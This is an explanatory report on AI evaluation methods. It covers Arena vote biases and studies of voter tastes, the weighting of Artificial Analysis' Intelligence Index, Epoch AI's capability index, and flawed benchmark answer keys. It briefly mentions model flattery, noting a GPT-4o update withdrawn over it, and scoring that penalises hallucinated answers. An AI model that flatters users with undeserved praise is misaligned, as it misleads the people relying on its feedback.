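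Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insulting answer. A correction for tone would treat such an answer as having a stylistic disadvantage, even though it followed the request well.

Flattery is harder to correct for than tone, because it depends on whether the praise is deserved. "This is a strong plan" is useful feedback on a good business plan, but flattery if the plan gets its fuel costs wrong. A count of positive words can't distinguish the two. Flattery can be serious enough that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it in April 2025. Confidence is similarly hard to correct for, since it improves a right answer and makes a wrong one worse. To correct for either, Arena would need to know which answers were accurate, and it has no answer key for its visitors' questions.

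Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival arena, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. A slow answer is a drawback for the user, but loading time is a poor measure of writing quality.

### Position and earlier turns

In May 2026, Arena also began correcting for two biases in votes from converted one-model chats in its text, vision, search and document arenas. Voters in these chats tend to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one in the earlier turns.

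The bias towards the left does little harm if each model appears equally often on both sides. If voters chose the left answer 55% of the time when two models were evenly matched, each model would win 55% of its votes on the left and 45% on the right, or 50% overall. The bias would still add noise to ratings based on few votes.

The advantage from earlier turns doesn't cancel out in this way. Suppose a third of converted chats had started with one company's models and 2% with another's. The first company's models would benefit in far more battles, even though Arena chose the competing models at random.

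The correction assumes that this advantage has nothing to do with quality. That is plausible if voters just like answers that match the style of the conversation so far. But many users may have picked the original model because they like how that company's models write. In that case, the extra votes partly reflect a real preference, and the correction removes some of it.

### Do voters notice errors?

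In the 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues described in the first section, voters agreed 73% to 83% of the time with graduate students who had checked the facts. Those battles were lopsided, and the models are now old.

A later check found less agreement between users and experts. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, had three experts judge 100 of its votes. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is at least 9 percentage points. The check was meant to test whether users were voting at random, and it shows they weren't, but a large share of individual votes did not match expert opinion.

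*Search Arena* points out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, so a voter who disagrees with an expert hasn't necessarily missed something. An expert might prefer a full history of a tax rule when the user just wanted the current rate.

Planted errors are a more direct test, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. They found a worrying leniency towards factual errors. Since the annotators included experts, replacing Arena's volunteers with better-qualified people might not solve the problem.

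The effect of missed errors on a leaderboard depends on whether they favour particular models. Suppose attentive voters would choose model A over model B 70% of the time, a lead of 147 points. If 30% of voters choose at random instead, A gets 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of the votes, a lead of 100 points. A's lead shrinks, but with enough votes the leaderboard will still show A ahead.

Suppose that model B makes more factual errors, but its fluent prose makes them hard to notice. Voters who don't check the facts will tend to favor B, and more votes will only make its undeserved lead look more certain. Arena's filter for anomalous voters can help with random votes but not with this problem, because voters who are fooled by a plausible answer vote much like everyone else.

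### Whose preferences count

Arena's voters are self-selected. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that they chose first to use Arena and then to vote. People who use AI only through an app at work, or who read both answers and leave without voting, don't affect the ratings.

Participation is also uneven. Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in a larger set from 2023 and 2024. About 57% of the votes in that set were on English prompts.

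A single Bradley-Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). The resulting ranking can hide how strongly users prefer one model over another. In an invented example, 60% of users choose model A 85% of the time, and the other 40% choose model B 99% of the time. A gets 51.4% of all votes and ranks first. On the rating scale, A leads by 301 points in the first group, and B leads by 798 in the second. Averaging these leads over all users puts B ahead by 139 points.

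A platform can detect this only if the same person repeatedly compares models on the same kind of task, which shows how consistently that person prefers one model. Arena has few such repeated comparisons because it has fewer than three votes per user.

Some evidence suggests that preferences vary by group. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fitted separate rankings to groups of Arena votes and found much more agreement within a language than across all votes. Some of that difference may come from the method, because separate rankings can fit the votes more closely than a single ranking can, including chance patterns in small groups.

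The same paper reports that Arena's overall ranking could predict the winner with at least 70% probability for only 10.3% of votes. This is weaker evidence that voters' tastes differ than it seems, because a 70% prediction requires a lead of 147 points and many battles are between models closer than that. Most of these battles would be hard to predict even if all voters had identical tastes.

Voters' preferences also vary by topic. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humour and engagement almost never explained votes on computer science questions but mattered more in the arts and humanities. When they ranked the models using only votes where GPT-4o had inferred a preference for conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4 third, although GPT-4 was the best model overall.

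In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 people with at least 25 battles in an early Arena dataset. Using Bradley-Terry scores, they found an average rank correlation of only 0.04 between these personal rankings and the overall one. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

Much of this result is probably noise. Each user submitted an average of 59 different prompts. The dataset had 20 models, with two per battle, so each model appeared about six times per user. By the rule in the previous section, the standard error of a rating from six votes is about 347/√6, or 142 points.

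Suppose that everyone had exactly the same tastes and that the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 120 points, which is plausible for a set that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. The expected correlation between one user's ranking and the true one would be about

120 / √(120² + 142²) = 0.65.

For a user with 25 votes, it would be about 0.48. Uncertainty about the opponents' ratings would lower both figures somewhat. So even if all users had the same tastes, their personal rankings would match the overall ranking only moderately well.

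Gârbacea and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from the same votes. The average correlation was 0.43, only a little lower than it would be if users had identical tastes. Dividing 0.43 by the two expected values gives a rough estimate of 0.7 to 0.9 for how closely a typical user's real preferences match the overall ranking.

The authors give more weight to the Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04. They argue that Elo averages away individual preferences and pulls personal rankings towards the overall one. But each user's Elo ratings start at 1000 for every model and use only that user's votes, so they contain no information about what other people preferred. If a user's votes had nothing to do with the overall ranking, the Elo correlation would also be close to zero. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore seems to have missed agreement between users' votes and the overall ranking. The fit can be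 unreliable with so few votes. If a model wins every battle, for example, no finite score fits best, and the result depends on how the software handles this.

Chance also explains most of the spread between users. With 20 models and no real relationship, rank correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the lowest of 115 would be near −0.6, close to the study's lowest of −0.55.

In a further test, Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. For Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when they used the average ratings as the prediction for every user. This would be better evidence of real differences between users, but the test included only 18 people, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction model by its performance on the same 18. The improvement would probably be smaller for new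 users.

Users surely differ, but these data provide little evidence of how much. A better test would split each person's votes into two halves and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does. It would need hundreds of votes per person.

Bakshi and colleagues found that a single score per language model predicted new Arena votes almost as well as more flexible statistical models, which allow cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If voters' different tastes led to many such cycles, single scores would predict votes badly. The average preference of Arena's voters is therefore fairly consistent, even if individual voters want different things.

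### Rising standards

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only dated versions that developers promise not to change and models with fixed public weights, because these should have stayed the same throughout. Their data covered 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

They estimated how the votes on each pair changed over time:

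chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023.

Because each pair has its own level, β measures only changes in how people voted on the same two models.

| Outcome | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
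| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", so an increase of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. A simple comparison of the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024 also supports an increase. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A shift to harder questions doesn't seem to explain the increase. Chen and colleagues still found a rise of 1.63 points a month after controlling for language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points a month for easy, single-turn English prompts. Changes to the website don't seem to explain it either, since the share also rose between updates. However, the dataset has no prompt texts, so prompts may have become harder in ways that its labels missed.

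The pool of voters also changed, but this explains at most part of the increase. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. The data list voters by network address, so some may be several people. People who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month. They may have become used to better AI elsewhere.

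Models on Arena improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024, but visitors rejected about the same share of answer pairs. A typical model from the end of that period would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start. Across all battles, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. This fits the idea that people judge a product against others of its kind.

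The study can't establish that better models caused the change. The models' average rating rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data equally well. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws, rather than expecting more. Either would lead them to judge the same answers more harshly.

**Why the ranking is more stable.** Chen and colleagues describe a voter who chooses "both are bad" if the better answer falls below a threshold r, and otherwise chooses the better answer. Suppose one plan for the grooming van deserves 6 out of 10 and another deserves 7. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second plan, and a voter with a threshold of 8 rejects both. The second plan is better in either case, because r only affects whether the voter rejects both plans.

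A higher threshold affects which battles end with a winner. If it mainly removed battles that the stronger model would have won, that model's share of the rest would fall. In 2024 the share didn't fall noticeably. The estimated change over the 7.4 months was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The evidence from 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models.

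If "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model, the gaps between ratings change more easily than the order. In a pair with the average vote shares in the study, 63.9% of votes pick a winner, and the stronger model gets two thirds of those. Its total share, including half of all ties and "both are bad" votes, is 60.7%, a lead of 75 rating points. If "both are bad" votes then rise by 14 percentage points at the expense of decisive votes, as they did in 2024, the stronger model's share falls to 58.3% and its lead to 58 rating points. The gap shrinks even though the models haven't become more alike and their order is the same.

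Absolute verdicts become harsher as users' standards rise. Of 18 models with enough votes for a separate estimate, 17 appeared to get significantly worse, although none had changed. A developer who tracked only user satisfaction could easily mistake this decline for a fault in the model. The same problem affects training data that label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, because a label from 2023 reflects a lower standard than one from 2024.

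One remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the comparison as a reference. For each of the 18 models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from battles that didn't involve it, then subtracted that drift from its results. This reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They recommend publishing the adjusted figure next to the unadjusted one, because people's needs may have grown, and a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

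## How a structured evaluation becomes a single index

A structured evaluation can also produce a single number, but its designers first have to combine scores from very different tests. Artificial Analysis combines them in its Intelligence Index using weights it sets by hand. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one ability score per language model from whatever test results exist, without hand-set weights.

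### From a task to a score

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index has been current since November 2026. It combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Outside groups wrote most of the tests, but Artificial Analysis runs them all.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes office projects from large sets of files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
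| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in real open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Solves computing problems on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out research tasks on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
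| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts, or admits not knowing them | 3,000 | 1 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Within each test, the company runs every language model under the same conditions, except for the differences in temperature and answer length described in the first section. The default temperature is 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out their working first. Models without reasoning can write up to 16,384 tokens. The company resends a request up to 30 times if it fails for technical reasons, but not if the answer is wrong. It then reviews any remaining failures by hand.

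The harness varies by test. Both Terminal-Bench tests use mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets the model run commands and always shows it the full record of what it has done so far. Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt use Stirrup, which Artificial Analysis wrote. Each agent test also limits the number of turns, from 50 in AutomationBench to 1,000 in Terminal-Bench-Science. GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond allow no tools.

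Even a test without tools can be run under different conditions. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, sends each PDF to the model developer's own document reader. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds page images for models that accept them, because a developer's document reader is a separate product that could raise or lower the score. The two companies also use different judges, so their scores on the same 100 tasks aren't comparable.

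Identical conditions can still favour some models. In HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image. A model that can't accept images gets only the text of these questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. If it would have answered 40% of the image questions correctly with the images, it loses up to 1.1 points on the index.

Programs grade the tests whose results are easy to check. A Terminal-Bench task counts as solved only if every one of its software tests passes. AutomationBench checks the final state of the simulated apps against a list of objectives and a list of guardrails, which are rules the model must not break. A task might be to email customers whose bills are overdue but leave out anyone who is disputing a charge. A model that meets three of four objectives gets 75%, but a single email to the wrong customer reduces the score to zero.

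LLM judges grade most of the rest. For HLE-Diamond and Omniscience, the judge only decides whether an answer means the same as the known one. FrontierCode combines software tests with a rubric that reflects whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. In GDP.pdf, the judge sees one criterion at a time and doesn't know which model wrote the answer.

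GDP.pdf counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about 13 criteria each. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would pass only about a third of its attempts. The best score was 33% when version 5 of the index appeared, so that model's answers could still have met most of the criteria.

Most of the tests report pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed. A model that makes three attempts at each of 70 tasks and succeeds in 84 of the 210 attempts scores 40%. It may have solved 28 tasks on all three attempts and the other 42 on none, or it may have had a 40% chance of success on every task. The score is the same in both cases, although the model is much easier to rely on in the first.

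These percentages also depend on which tasks the designers kept. The full CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models all solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 72% for GPT-6 Astra and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. If both models solved all 30 easier problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set. Leaving them out makes the gap easier to see, but 72% is not the share of research-level physics that GPT-6 Astra can do.

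### From nine scores to one number

The index is the sum of each score times its weight. Here is the calculation for an invented model.

| Test | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 0.50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| AutomationBench | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| GDP.pdf | 0.30 | 5 | 1.5 |
| FrontierCode | 0.30 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.40 | 15 | 6.0 |
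| CritPt | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Omniscience, accuracy | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Omniscience, non-hallucination | 0.70 | 5 | 3.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **41.0** |

Briefcase produces a rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.50.

Omniscience has two scores because a model that doesn't answer correctly may have either given a false answer (a hallucination) or declined to answer. Suppose the invented model got 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, gave 450 false answers and declined the other 1,050. Its accuracy is 0.50. It declined 1,050 of the 1,500 questions it didn't get right, so its non-hallucination score is 0.70.

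The weights determine when a model should answer a question rather than decline it. With the current weights, answering one more of the declined questions raises this model's expected total only if the answer has more than about a 59% chance of being right. If accuracy had the full 15% and non-hallucination had none, any answer with some chance of being right would raise the expected total.

Small changes to the weights can also reorder models. Suppose a rival has the same scores as the invented model, except for 0.62 on Terminal-Bench and 0.30 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The rival's total is 40.7, slightly below the first model's 41.0. If Artificial Analysis instead gave Terminal-Bench 15% and FrontierCode 10%, the reverse of the current weights, the rival would lead by 42.3 to 42.0. The right weighting depends not on the scores but on whether readers care more about solving problems on a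 command line or about writing code that maintainers would accept.

Changing the tests can have larger effects. Under the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader. When version 5 replaced several tests and changed how much each test counted, the gap grew to 12 points. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counted as open-weight although nobody could download it yet. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind.

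The total can also hide an uneven profile. Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 with 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The would-be dog groomer from the first section needs a business plan, so knowledge work matters more than science for that purpose. With 70% of the weight on knowledge work and 10% on each of the other three categories, the same model would get 34.8.

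Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine and finance, built largely from the same tests. According to its Japanese-language guide, *能力指数の方法論*, each index's weights reflect how often each ability is used in real work in that field. In the finance index, business knowledge and multi-step office work each count for 30%. Such weights have a clearer justification than giving four parts 25% each, though someone still has to decide which test represents which ability.

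The total also has sampling error, since a different set of tasks might have suited a model better. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, and a model got the same result on a task at every attempt, the invented model's total would have a 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 points. Nearly all of this comes from the coding and science tests, which have half the weight but only 308 tasks between them. When version 5 appeared on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. The margin of error for the difference between two models is harder to estimate because they attempt the same tasks, but a one-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

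### Estimating ability from overlapping tests

A weighted average needs a score from every model on every test. The ECI can do without this because it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula resembles Bradley-Terry, with a benchmark in place of an opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there, as two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 illustrate.

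| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record index score of 174 in November 2026. A model at that level should score about 91% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and over 99% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

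Two models that took different tests can be compared if other models took both. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and models that score 50% on the second score about 88% on the first. On the curve, that gap makes the second test 20 points harder, so if the first has a difficulty of 130, the second has 150. Model A took only the first test and scored 73%, which puts it at 140. Model B took only the second and scored 50%, which puts it at 150. B ranks higher despite its lower percentage, and the formula predicts that A would score 27% on B's test.

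Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its capability.

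Benchmarks differ in how much they affect the index, even though they have no assigned weights. If they are equally noisy, a score's influence is roughly proportional to α² × p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. For a model at ECI 145, ARC-AGI has about seven times as much influence as WeirdML. A model at ECI 165 should score about 98% on ARC-AGI, where the curve is nearly flat, so WeirdML has about 30% more influence than ARC-AGI. A weighted average would give each test the same weight for both models.

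Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks. Adding ten mathematics tests would shift the index towards mathematical ability, even if nobody set a weight. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out ratings based on comparisons, such as those from Arena's web development leaderboard, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

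Epoch AI's index also lacks identical test conditions. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, some from other evaluators and some from developers' reports, so different models may have used different harnesses on the same benchmark. The fit allows for noise in the scores, but it can't correct for a developer that publishes only its best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by including results from sources that publish every outcome.

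Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It needs two because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Arena needs only one fixed model because its formula has the same slope for every battle.

In theory, each ECI point represents an equal step in capability, so going from 100 to 110 is as large an advance as going from 140 to 150. The same progress can look different on another scale. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete, counted in human working time. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the match still held, that steady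 rise would equal a sevenfold increase in time horizon each year. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs show essentially the same thing on different scales, and that neither really measures capability. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for deciding whether progress is steady or accelerating.

In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability is in that range.

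The two fixed models have no interval, so every other interval describes a position relative to them. This is partly why intervals tend to be wider far from 130 and 150. In data from September 2026, before the switch, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with a range of 148.6 to 150.8. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8, which overlapped almost entirely with GPT-5.5 Pro's range of 159.0 to 164.9.

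The new fit also allows direct comparisons between models, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). If one model is ahead of another in 70% of the plausible sets, it has a 70% chance of being more capable, again assuming that the statistical model is right.

The new fit's noise distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticised the effect of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes as many ECI points as going from 50% to 91%, so the cut-off can matter for a model with several perfect scores.

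### What each index assumes

The Intelligence Index is based on the assumption that its nine tests represent useful work in suitable proportions. It is fairly plausible that the individual tasks represent useful work, because people who do such work wrote or reviewed many of them. The proportions are harder to defend, because few users spend a tenth of their time on research-level physics and the tests are primarily in English. Someone who accepts the tests but not the proportions can use the separate scores instead of the total.

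The ECI assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the differences in scores, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't literally true. They found that the formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. A single number therefore captures much of the variation, at least across models that range from very weak to very strong.

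A single index works less well for models of similar strength. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A later breakdown in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows a similar split, with GPT-6 Astra leading Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailing it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

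When version 5 of the Intelligence Index launched, six models led at least one of its nine tests. If a single ability explained every score, the same model would lead them all, apart from chance. Some of the leads were small enough to be chance, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are hard to explain that way. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the leader had 63%.

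People are an even clearer counterexample to a single ability scale. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many language models do the reverse. No single scale can produce both patterns, because higher ability on it raises the expected score on every benchmark.

A four-axis version of the index, from August 2026, addresses this by estimating four abilities for each person or model and how much each ability contributes to the score on each benchmark. The abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that involve taking actions, and older question-answering tests. This version was much better than the one-ability version at predicting scores left out of the fit. It placed the best models above every group of human test-takers on scientific knowledge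 but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

The evidence for these particular four abilities is weaker than the evidence that there is more than one. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated fits agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. The fourth ability may mostly reflect the age of the tests that measure it, since hardly anyone has run them on recent models.

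### What voting can't provide

When every model attempts the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose model A solves 42 of 70 tasks and model B solves 35, including 30 that A also solves. A leads by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.8. If each model had attempted its own random set of 70 tasks, the standard error would be 8.4. On Arena, two models answer the same prompt only when they are matched against each other.

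Checkable answers also show what went wrong. A failed AutomationBench task identifies the objective the model missed or the guardrail it broke, whereas an Arena vote records only which answer the visitor preferred.

Separate scores for parts of a single test can reveal a model's weaknesses. On HLE-Diamond, GPT-6 Astra answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 50% of the knowledge questions. A company that planned to connect the model to its own documents might care little about the knowledge score.

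A structured evaluation can also measure the cost of each result. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting for effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 but scored 35. GPT-6.1 Sol was therefore a much better choice for about a dollar a task, although it ranked below Claude Opus 5.5 in the main list. These averages count each test's cost in proportion to its weight in the index, so the choice of weights affects the cost per task as well as the score.

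Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* reports speed alongside cost. It estimates the time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model generates by its output speed. A faster model can therefore take longer than a slower one if it needs many more tokens.

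## What fixed test suites miss or get wrong

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026. Some changes replaced tests that had become too easy. Others corrected the grading or made it harder for developers to train on the questions. These problems can distort a score even when every model gets the same tasks under the same conditions.

### Tests that become too easy

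A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives an example from the launch of version 4.0 of the index. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.68%, a difference of less than a tenth of one problem.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Leader at launch |
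|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Out: MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench. In: office work, factual recall, research physics | GPT-5.2, 51 |
| 4.1 | June | Out: IFBench, a test of following instructions. More weight on agent tasks | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August | New graders for three tests | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| 4.2 | September | Out: GPQA Diamond. In: AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | Claude Fable 5.1 |
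| 5.0 | October | Two new tests, three upgraded ones | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

A fixed test can saturate quickly. In January, the best score on CritPt, the physics test, was 11.6%. By October, seven leading models could reliably solve the 30 problems that version 5 leaves out. The rise came partly from better models, but also from corrections to faulty problems and from letting models run code while they worked.

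Replacing a test in a suite makes new total scores incomparable with earlier ones. If a test carries a tenth of the suite's weight, a model that scores 90% on it gets 9 points toward its total. If a harder test replaces it and the model scores 40%, it gets 4 points, and its total falls by 5 although the model hasn't changed.

The move from version 4.0 to 4.1 had this effect. The older scores below come from a copy of the leaderboard dated 31 May, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and the newer ones were published by Artificial Analysis (2026) on 16 June.

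| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

Because the models' scores fell by different amounts, readers can't convert old scores by subtracting a constant. Someone who compared Kimi K2.6's 54 from May with Claude Opus 4.8's 56 from June would think the two models were nearly equal. When both were scored on the same version, they were 7 or 13 points apart, depending on the version.

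The harder tests do separate models better. When version 5 replaced version 4.3, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort grew from 10 points to 20, according to Artificial Analysis.

The company's main remedy is to publish scores for all listed models on the current version. With version 5 it also launched a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. Epoch AI's index has less of this problem because it can add a benchmark without discarding old results. There is also a case for changing tests less often. Before version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches.

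### Wrong answer keys and unreliable judges

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was part of the index until October 2026. The research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 of its chemistry and biology questions, using human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

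Selecting questions that leading models got wrong probably made this worse, because a model can fail a question either because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and a model's response matches the official answer on 85% of the sound questions and 2% of the faulty ones. Then 26% of the questions the model "fails" are faulty. Reviewers could have caught many of the faulty questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

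This kind of selection is also unfair to the models used for it, since the exam consists of questions they failed. Artificial Analysis therefore advises against comparing those models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with later ones on this exam.

*HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of the exam, reports that seven leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, roughly a quarter of the exam was faulty. The index now uses HLE-Diamond, a different revision by the exam's original publishers.

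Errors also turn up in tests that evaluators write themselves. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys in its own 100-question test of reasoning over long documents. Before the corrections, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored about 84%. The errors would also have lowered strong models' scores more than weak models', because a weak model would have missed many of those questions anyway.

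Using several LLM judges doesn't necessarily make up for a bad one. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared the majority votes of judge panels with reference labels on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 6 | 19% |
| LLMEval² (choosing the better answer) | 5 | 21% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 17 | 23% |
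| Chatbot Arena (predicting the user's vote) | 17 | 34% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% |

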